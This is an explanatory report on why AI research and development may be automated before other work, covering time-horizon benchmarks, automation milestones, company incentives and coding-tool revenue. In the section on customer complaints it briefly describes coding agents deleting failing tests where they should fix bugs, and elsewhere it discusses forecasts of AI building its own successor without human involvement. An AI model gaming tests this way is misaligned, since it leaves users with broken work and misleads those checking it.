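# Why AI research may be automated early: company incentives, code data and task difficulty

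## What is claimed about the order in which AI abilities arrive?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI models, which includes choosing questions, designing experiments, writing and running code, and interpreting the results. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. They became good at programming before most other paid work, and some forecasters expect them to become good at the rest of AI R&D while many other professions still depend on people. Researchers disagree about why the abilities arrive in this order and how far it will hold.

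AI models have improved quickly at programming. SWE-bench tests whether a model can solve real problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Clark writes in *Automating AI Research* that the best score was about 2% when the test launched in late 2023, achieved by Claude 2, and that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in 2026. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes both models.) The test can measure little further improvement, since some of the remaining failures probably reflect flaws in the problems themselves.

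A second measure has a higher ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve, p(t), for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The model's 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. According to Clark, the longest horizon was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025.

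The time horizon has kept growing in 2026, faster than people close to the work expected. In January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, conceded that the guess already looked much too low. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's set contained few very long tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the new set, the best models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026),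 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

These figures describe programming and related fields. METR drew the tasks behind its original chart mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chose ones with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In other fields, METR found that horizons also grow exponentially but are at different levels, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. AI is therefore improving at other kinds of work too, and the claim that coding came early is about how far ahead it is.

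The size of its lead on real work, as opposed to test tasks, is less certain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is a reason to be careful about reading "a working week" as a week of an employee's ordinary duties. METR similarly warns that its tasks suit a newcomer with no background knowledge of the project, and that most jobs consist of messier work.

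### The parts of AI research and development

A researcher might, for example, start with the idea that a model would learn mathematics faster if it met easy problems before hard ones. The researcher then designs an experiment, perhaps training two small models on the same problems, one in order of difficulty and the other in random order. Someone writes the code, starts the two training runs and restarts them when a machine fails. Someone then analyses the results and decides whether a small difference is real, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether finding out is worth the computing power.

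Most leading AI companies divide AI research between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), a report on an expert workshop published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the jobs differ. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and make things faster. In practice, many people do both jobs.

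Most or all of the engineers' share is called machine-learning engineering, which means building, running, debugging and speeding up training and experiments. The scientists' share depends on research judgement, which means choosing which questions and experiments deserve time and computing power, and drawing sound conclusions from the results. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described software engineering as a large part of AI research even before the current generation of tools.

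Toner and colleagues also rank the work roughly by how hard it looks to automate. From easiest to hardest, they list software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) for the last two. METR's November update included a few tasks of this more open kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, which METR's staff do for a living. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the same models can finish a week of programming.

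### Three milestones

People who say that AI is "automating AI research" may mean any of three things, and arguments often go wrong because one side means the weakest of these and the other means the strongest.

Automated coding is the least demanding ability. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. In August 2026 the group restated this as the point where the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because the restated version compares AI without programmers to programmers without AI, a company could pass that point and still keep some programmers who add something to what the AI does.

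Automated machine-learning engineering requires more of an AI, which has to carry out an experiment that somebody else has chosen. It must prepare the data, write the training code, notice when a run has gone wrong, find out why, and get a good result on limited hardware. Clark cites several measurements of this ability. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Anthropic has its models speed up the training code for a small language model, and the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Results were weaker where the model had to improve another model's general abilities. On PostTrainBench, the best systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions that human specialists had tuned.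 Clark concludes that AI can already automate a great deal of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but leaves open how much of AI research it can do.

Fully automated AI research also includes research judgement. The AI Futures Project calls a system that achieves this a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Clark calls it "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and gives it at least a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

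The gap between automated coding and automated research matters because faster coding does not shorten the rest of a project. If coding takes up a share c of a research project and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s) times as fast. When coding is half the work, a tenfold gain in coding speed makes the project about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Toner and colleagues list it as one of several ways in which automation might play out. Others on their list are less restrictive. In one, faster progress soon removes the bottlenecks.

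AI Futures Project treats coding and judgement as separate stages for a related reason. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, but each one uses computing power, which is limited. Better judgement, which the group calls "research taste", lets the company learn more from each experiment.

### How a company makes a model, and where it takes aim

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each successive fragment of an enormous quantity of text and code, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the fragment that actually followed slightly more likely. The model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else this way, without anyone teaching them separately. But the company chooses the training data, including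 how much of it should be code, which sources to filter out and what to buy.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and is more targeted. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, a program can produce the score, for instance by running the finished code against a set of tests. An RL environment packages a task with the tools to attempt it and a way to score it. Somebody has to build or buy an environment for each kind of task, so a company chooses the skills it wants almost one by one. Building environments is becoming easier. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company reported using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them.

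Then the company tests the model on benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks affects the next model rather than this one, because staff tend to work on the scores that they and their competitors watch. A company that tracks ten coding benchmarks and none for bookkeeping will learn about its model's coding failures before its bookkeeping failures.

The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) divides AI training into three periods. At first, developers trained each system for a particular task. From about 2019 to 2023, they trained models on broad internet data, and the models improved at nearly everything at once, mostly without anyone intending the particular gains. Since then, developers have again targeted particular abilities, using selected data and RL environments. The division is rough, and developers always had some purpose in choosing pretraining data,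 but it shows when a company's preferences began to matter more.

Measured progress sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of ability and found acceleration in three of them. In the best fit, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power on each answer all arrived within the same few months, so Epoch AI cannot say how much each contributed. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

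### Two meanings of "early"

"AI research may be automated early" can mean that it is automated before most other jobs, such as accounting, teaching and law. For coding, much of the evidence on this is already available. The phrase can also mean that AI research is automated before any AI matches people at everything, and so far there are only forecasts about that.

The AI Futures Project calls the all-round system Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning one that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows the work down. They gave the all-round system a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given the automated researcher a 50% chance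 of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. Forecasts that change this much in three months deserve caution, but they do show that automated research might arrive only shortly before all-round AI.

How long the gap lasts between automating AI research and automating other work depends on whether ability at AI research carries over to other fields, and the workshop participants disagreed about this. Some thought it self-evident that an AI good enough to do AI research would be good at many other things. Others thought that each new field would need its own costly collection of data. In that case, as Toner and colleagues point out, a company might automate its own research and still have little to offer a hospital or a factory for some time. Research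 judgement may also require such wide abilities that only an all-round AI will have it. AI research would then not be automated ahead of other work, even though coding ability had arrived early.

### Four candidate explanations

Four explanations for the head start of coding are in circulation.

1. AI companies want to automate their own research before anything else, so they train models in the skills it requires (strategic aim).
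2. Programmers and their employers pay well for coding tools, so companies improve what sells (revenue).
3. Code exists in huge quantities, and a computer can check automatically whether much of it works, so it suits current training methods (data and checkability).
4. Programming is easier for AI systems to learn than most other work, and would be even if every kind of work received the same money, staff, data and computing power (intrinsic difficulty).

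All four can be partly true, and they are hard to separate because they favour the same skills. Epoch AI, for example, says that the companies have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics, and that correct answers in both are easy to verify. A company may well have targeted them because answers were easy to verify, and it may also have expected to sell the result and use it in its own research.

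## Why would AI companies want to automate their own research first?

A company that trains a model to do AI research can use it to build a better model, and then use the better model to build the next one, whereas a model trained to do bookkeeping mainly gives the company a service to sell. The strategic explanation for coding's head start is that companies concentrate on the skills their own research needs, because those skills speed up whatever they do afterwards.

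In the most advanced form of AI research automation, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people, and the successor does the same. Companies have an incentive to automate research well before that stage, and would have one even if no AI ever reached it.

### How gains in research build on each other

A company's models improve because its staff think of better training methods, test them in experiments and use the ones that work in the next model. If the current model can do part of this work, the same staff can test more ideas in a month, so the next model arrives sooner or is better than it would have been. That model can then do more of the work, and so on. Making a model better at bookkeeping helps to improve the next model only through the money it earns.

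In a video for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, co-founder Tom Brown told investors about "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company get the same result from less computing power. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, transcribed parts of the video. If a model of a certain ability needs 100 units of computing power, a multiplier of 4 cuts that to 25. The company can save the other 75 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers compound, so three separate doublings are equivalent to having eight times the hardware. Brown expects Claude eventually to find multipliers by itself, at an increasing rate.

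Progress may not speed up, because improvements also get harder to find. Suppose each new model makes research m times as fast as the previous one did, but takes d times as much research to produce. If the first takes T months, the model n generations later takes T × (d/m)ⁿ months. As an invented example, suppose T is 12 and m is 1.5. When d is 1.2, the first four models take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. When d is 1.8, progress slows, and they take 12, 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months. But with d at 1.8, a competitor whose models didn't help with research would need about 70 months for its fourth model. Automating research can therefore be worth a great deal to a company even if it never causes runaway progress.

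The speed-up m is unlikely to stay constant. As OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort as AI takes over the rest, and computing power may become a tighter limit. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) nevertheless predicts compounding gains even if Claude never develops good research judgement. Anthropic reasons that major new ideas are years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People would mostly set directions, which the company estimates is less than a tenth of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If setting directions were 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would still allow a speed-up of up to 20 times, provided the company had enough computing power to run all the experiments.

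Anthropic also describes how the process could stall. More data and computing power might not produce good research judgement, in which case progress would require a new way to build models. Chip factories and electricity grids might also grow too slowly. The company considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving.

### Paleka's claim that companies are automating one job

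In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Daniel Paleka argues that all the serious competitors are working to automate a single job, AI R&D. In Paleka's view, they put off developing other abilities until further work on research automation brings diminishing returns, except for abilities that help them raise capital, attract staff or earn money. The industry is also too small to pursue many priorities at once. Paleka thinks this is why the only competent AI agents at the time of writing, in 2025, were coding agents.

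The same essay divides AI training into three periods by whether developers intended the progress they got. Progress was intentional at first, unintentional from 2019 to 2023, and then intentional again. A company's priorities can strongly influence which skills come first only when progress is intentional. Paleka expects another period in which RL improves some abilities that nobody trained for, but doubts the gains will be as broad as before, because the abilities still missing are more specialised and have less in common.

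Nearly all the improvement on SWE-bench came after companies had gone back to targeting particular skills, which fits this history. But the same pattern would appear if companies had targeted many skills and coding had improved the most.

Paleka looks for compounding in the whole company, because a researcher who works faster mostly improves models and only occasionally their own tools. A company can find the work that slows its staff down, train a model to do it, and move people and computers to wherever they help most. It can also record its researchers at work and train a model to imitate them.

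Paleka expects companies to target mostly engineering tasks, including turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing small failures, checking for bugs, and noticing odd results. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and a company can collect many examples of them and score a model's attempts. But nobody really knows how to train research judgement, and evidence that an idea was good may arrive long after the idea itself. A company that wanted to automate all of AI R&D would therefore still automate the engineering first. Strategic incentives can explain why companies chose AI research over accounting, but explaining why coding came before judgement also requires considering what data is available and how easily work can be checked.

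If Paleka is right about priorities, a delay in automating AI research probably means that the problem is hard, because so many capable people are trying to speed up the research that easy gains should not remain unused for long. A delay in automating bookkeeping is weaker evidence of difficulty, since it may only mean that few people have tried.

Paleka infers these priorities from companies' incentives and products, and gives no figures for their spending. The claim is also hard to refute by pointing to work in other fields, because it makes a very broad exception for earning money. For example, a company that trains a model for lawyers can say that it is raising money for research.

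### What the companies say they are aiming for

OpenAI has set target dates for automating its own research. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Altman described these goals as the "core thrust of our research program". In March 2026, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) reported that the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years. To build it, OpenAI was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined a whole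 research laboratory inside a data centre.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defines an intern as an AI that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged its own results.

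The definition also leaves a lot of the work to people. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. They had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as extra hands for human researchers, who decide what needs doing. This limited claim is believable, since the best models in METR's November tests could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

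Even the system OpenAI plans for 2028 would work under human supervision. The company wants it to advance both deep learning, the technique behind current models, and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It gives reasons for building the system other than beating competitors, including cheaper AI, faster alignment research and better defences against dangerous AI. But it says these reasons do not settle whether rapid recursive self-improvement is desirable, and that it does not yet know how to get all the way to such self-improvement safely.

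Anthropic calls its version of automated AI research "closing the loop". In its June essay, the term referred to a future stage, dated "20XX?", in which agents would build and train models themselves. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this stage and that the outcome was not inevitable.

By the autumn, closing the loop had become part of Anthropic's case to investors. The company filed the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz concludes that closing the loop is the core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Self-improving AI remained prominent in the prospectus even though, Mowshowitz thinks, the company played down the dangers and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

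Google DeepMind's aims are harder to document. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope coding agents will eventually improve the models themselves, but it quotes nobody at Google on the subject and gives no target or date.

### The fear that a rival will get there first

If one company's models speed up its research and another's do not, the gap between them widens with every model. In the invented example above, the company without AI help needs 70 months for a model that its competitor builds in about 21. A company that doubts automated research will work might still pursue it, because it could lose its whole business if its doubts are wrong.

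This pressure is easiest to see when people at the companies want to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. Mowshowitz finds a similar position in Anthropic's prospectus. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does.

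AI companies can still pause some research despite competition. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model. Over the next week, Astra's computing power in the RL work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

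Anthropic tried to keep rivals from using its model for AI research. In June 2026 it announced safeguards that would make Claude Fable 5 less helpful, without notifying users, to people developing leading language models, for example with pretraining or the design of AI chips. Its stated reasons were that recent models could accelerate their own development and that it did not want to help the people most willing to break its terms of service. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it backed away from the policy after researchers protested, according to Willison.

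Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison, replied that a company worried about self-improvement should instead stop using its best model for its own research and let everyone else use it. His objection is a fair test of the safety argument, since Anthropic's policy would not have slowed its own research. Whatever its motive, Anthropic was treating help with AI research as more sensitive than an ordinary product.

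A lead is worth less if competitors can copy it quickly. Researchers share ideas and tools, as Paleka notes, and rivals can often buy access to the same coding agents. Brown told investors that Anthropic's compute multipliers are hard to replicate, but a company selling shares has an incentive to say so.

### Whether the stated goals decide where the money goes

The same doubt applies to the goals themselves, because companies that build AI need a great deal of capital. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that the share offering makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* treats the June essay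 as marketing.

These critics identify a strong motive to exaggerate, but some evidence suggests the goals are sincere. Altman attached dates to OpenAI's targets, so missing them would have been obvious. Anthropic's hidden safeguards angered researchers and brought in no money. By August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, so the company was at least spending heavily on AI for its own research.

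A sincere goal may still have little influence on training budgets, and very little public evidence shows how companies divide them. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* makes the most direct claim, but it is second-hand. It cites MIT Technology Review as reporting that OpenAI refocused its entire research operation on the automated researcher and redirected resources to it, but gives no amounts. OpenAI's September report covers its researchers' use of agents and shifts in computing power between models, but does not break down training by coding, law, medicine and office work. Brown's presentation treated Anthropic's computing power as a single pool.

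OpenAI's public targets are also weak evidence about why companies built coding agents, because the agents were already on sale when Altman announced the targets in October 2025. Anthropic had released its own agent, Claude Code, eight months earlier. Companies may still have had the same aim for years before they announced it, and Paleka believed in 2025 that automating engineering had been the industry's focus "for a while".

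Even a full breakdown of spending by skill might not reveal whether a company cares more about revenue or about automating its own research, because the same training run can serve both. Training a model to repair broken programs improves a product for the company's customers and a tool for its researchers. Fast Company likewise describes coding tools as a source of revenue now and a possible route to self-improving AI later.

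## Does revenue from coding tools decide what models are trained to do?

Coding tools already bring in billions of dollars a year, so AI companies would have reason to train models to program even if none of them wanted to automate its own research. But revenue can explain coding's head start only if it came early enough and affected what companies train models to do.

### How much coding tools earn

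AI companies usually report run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A product that earns $200 million in one month has a run-rate of $2.4 billion, whether or not it keeps selling at that pace. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, had a run-rate of more than $2.5 billion, over twice the figure at the start of the year. That was about 18% of the whole company's run-rate of $14 billion.

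That share understates how much Anthropic earns from programming. Other firms' coding tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, also run partly on Anthropic's models, and what those firms pay counts as sales of model access. Anthropic's prospectus does not give a total for programming, because it divides revenue by how customers pay, and programmers pay through both usage fees and subscriptions. Usage fees made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and subscriptions about 20%, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the prospectus.

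Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in that half-year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It took in another $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, according to the amended prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Later figures for Claude Code are outside estimates. 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites the data firm TickerTrends, which put the run-rate at about $14.4 billion in late July and $15.1 billion by 10 August. Another version of the same article, 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), puts the whole company's run-rate at about $65 billion at the end of July. Claude Code's share would then be about 22%, not much higher than in February, so the rest of the business, some of which is also coding, would have grown almost as fast.

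Coding customers stand out more for how much each one spends. In the third quarter, Anthropic's Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month. This compares an average with the heaviest users, so it exaggerates the gap between an ordinary programmer and an ordinary office worker.

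Spending on coding agents is heavy because they use so many tokens. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Summarising a long email might take 2,000 tokens of reading and 300 of writing, which costs less than 4 cents. A coding agent repeatedly reads many files, changes some, runs the tests and reads the results. If it reads a million tokens and writes 100,000, the task costs $15 before any discount for text the model has already processed. A programmer can start several such tasks in a day.

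OpenAI's rival product, Codex, is harder to value because OpenAI mostly publicises user numbers. Codex and ChatGPT for Work, a related agent for office tasks, together had more than 40 million weekly users in October, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). 虎嗅网 pointed out in August that no public data showed how many Codex users would become high-paying business customers. OpenAI's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

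Cursor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion by February 2026, after doubling in about three months, according to SnippetCloud's *The State of AI Coding Tools in 2026*, which cites Bloomberg. *AI Coding Agents, Software Development Automation, and the Reconstruction of Developer Tools* reports that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot has 20 million paying users. At $10 a month each, they would bring in $2.4 billion a year, which is hard to believe. The research firm CB Insights estimated the whole market for coding agents at $4.2 billion in December 2025, with Cursor and Claude Code holding about 24% each, according to AI Info Trend's *Who Dominates the $4.2B Coding AI Agent Market?*. That left about $2.2 billion for all other tools, including Copilot, so the 20 million may include people who use Copilot free.

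### Why programmers paid first

Programmers are expensive, so a tool that saves them a little time can be worth a lot. Suppose a programmer costs an employer $15,000 a month. A coding agent that costs $1,500 a month pays for itself if it saves a tenth of the programmer's time. For an employee who costs $5,000 a month, the same tool would have to save nearly a third of their time.

Also, programmers already did nearly all their work on computers, in a form that a language model could read. 字母榜 adds that they have clear tasks, existing code and test results, so it is easier to tell whether an AI has finished a programming job than other office work. An agent may need to know what a customer said over lunch to help a sales manager, but it can start on a programming project as soon as it has access to the files.

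The people who use coding tools can also judge them. A programmer can try an agent for an afternoon, read the code it writes and run it. A hospital manager buying a diagnostic tool would need doctors, and probably a trial, to find out whether it works. Anthropic's prospectus, as 极客公园 summarises it, describes developers as credible judges of technology who often persuade their employers to adopt it. This let Anthropic grow with a smaller sales team than other large suppliers of business software.

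Finally, many programming mistakes are easy to undo. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can go back to one within seconds, so an agent that fails three times in ten may still save time. An accountant, by contrast, may not discover an error in a tax return until the following year. Mistakes in some code, such as the software that runs a bank's payments, are more serious, but programmers can start by using agents for work where mistakes do little harm.

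Readable files and clear test results make a coding agent easier to sell, but they also make a model easier to train. Programming could therefore have become both profitable and an early AI skill for the same reasons, even if revenue had little influence on training.

### How revenue could change training

For every dollar it spent on computing, including the cost of training new models, Anthropic earned about 40 cents in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). A company with that much revenue can afford to train more, but it can spend the money it earns from programmers on training models in law as easily as in code.

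By 2026, customers' payments were probably not the main limit on Anthropic's training. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion in October. But it was short of computing power. The prospectus states that customers wanted more than the company could supply, so sales and training competed for the same machines. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power rented under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones. This was one of the main reasons for an operating loss of $567 million.

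Coding revenue may have mattered more as a way of attracting that capital. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, about 12 times Claude Code's run-rate revenue. Coatue was one of the round's two lead investors, and its founder, Philippe Laffont, credited Anthropic's progress to its focus on coding agents and business customers. If investors treat coding sales as evidence that a company will succeed, each dollar of sales can attract several dollars of investment.

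Revenue can also influence which research a company chooses. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's prospectus, which, according to 极客公园, states that the company organises its research priorities, product plans and marketing around business use. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* likewise reports that Anthropic concentrated on businesses and coding and declined to make image generators, browsers or shopping tools. But business use covers much more than programming, and a general statement of priorities does not show how much training each skill receives.

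Customers' complaints can affect training in a more specific way. Suppose programmers complain that an agent deletes a failing test when it should fix the bug. Staff can recreate the problem in a small project, write a program that marks down any attempt that deletes the test, and try each new model on it. They can then use the same project as an RL environment to train the next model to fix the bug. Complaints about code are much more useful for this than, say, a complaint that a memo was dull, because they often come with the files and the error message. Where a customer's terms allow it, companies can also learn from records of real sessions, which show where an agent got stuck and how the programmer responded.

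Customers' complaints about cost may have influenced how models are trained. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that businesses were resisting their AI bills and might switch to cheaper models. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. By October, Anthropic was telling investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). But the company was short of computing power and would have wanted a more efficient model even if nobody had complained.

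Competition for customers also puts pressure on companies to keep improving their models' coding. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, so a company that stopped working on coding could soon fall behind. But the report also notes that switching is costly for businesses that have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software. Those customers might stay with a slightly worse model for a while, which weakens the pressure to improve.

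OpenAI's Codex is the best evidence that a rival's revenue can redirect a company's effort. According to 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), OpenAI treated Codex as a research project when it launched in April 2025, and gave it far fewer resources than ChatGPT. Claude Code then became a large business. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialised for the product, and Codex later became one of the company's strategic priorities. 虎嗅网 attributes the change to the revenue available from business customers, which had helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI. By November, OpenAI was promoting Codex to win more of these customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). OpenAI was also trying to build an automated researcher at the time, so revenue was probably not its only reason.

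Revenue from coding tools mostly gives companies a reason to improve models at programming, rather than at AI research as a whole. Customers want software that works, and very few need help deciding which experiment to run on a new language model. Revenue could therefore explain why companies trained models to write and test code, but it gives them much less reason to train research judgement.

### Whether the ability came before the money

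Coding tools may sell well because models were already good at code. A company cannot sell an agent that fixes bugs until it has a model that can fix them, and at the end of 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench. The table compares the time horizons that Clark and METR reported with the dates of products and revenue figures. Anthropic's revenue totals up to the end of 2025 come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and Claude Code's revenue figure for November 2025 comes from InterCapital, an investment firm.

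| Year | Longest 50% time horizon | Agents launched | Claude Code run-rate | Anthropic's total run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 minutes | – | – | $87 million (January 2024) |
| 2024 | 40 minutes | – | – | $1 billion (December) |
| 2025 | 6 hours | Claude Code (February), Codex (April) | $1 billion (November) | $9 billion (end of year) |
| 2026 | About a working week (November) | Claude Cowork (January) | About $15 billion (August) | About $65 billion (July) |

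METR's time horizon grew about eightfold from 2022 to 2023 and tenfold from 2023 to 2024, before either company sold a coding agent. It grew ninefold in 2025, when Claude Code's revenue was small for most of the year. In 2026 it grew about sevenfold, although METR had changed its tasks by then, so the last two figures are not strictly comparable. The growth rate stayed roughly the same throughout, but it should have risen once the money arrived if revenue from coding agents had been the main cause of progress.

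Revenue could still have influenced what models were trained to do. Companies can train for a market they expect to have, and GitHub Copilot, which at first mainly completed lines of code, had been on sale since 2022. If each improvement costs more than the last, companies may also have needed the new revenue just to keep improving models at the same pace.

Sales have also followed changes in the models. Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. In February, GPT-5.3 Codex matched Anthropic's best model on a general measure of ability and beat it by more than 10% on the main coding benchmarks, according to 虎嗅网. By June, Codex had 5 million users. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. Within days, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 8 million users, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

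Better models caused only part of this growth. OpenAI released a desktop application for Codex in February and later gave users free allowances. On the day it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI also moved Codex into ChatGPT's desktop application and launched ChatGPT Work, which made both products easier to find. The later totals therefore include people who came for office work.

Anthropic's summer looks like the same effect in reverse. Its revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters, based on the new filing and the first-quarter figure of $4.73 billion in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). In the third quarter it grew by 47%. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to the competition, with users disliking several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra being impressive. But Mowshowitz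 also mentions possible seasonal effects and worries about how Anthropic's Fable model retains data. 字母榜 explains Claude Code's slowdown differently, saying that most of the programmers who were easiest to win over already used it.

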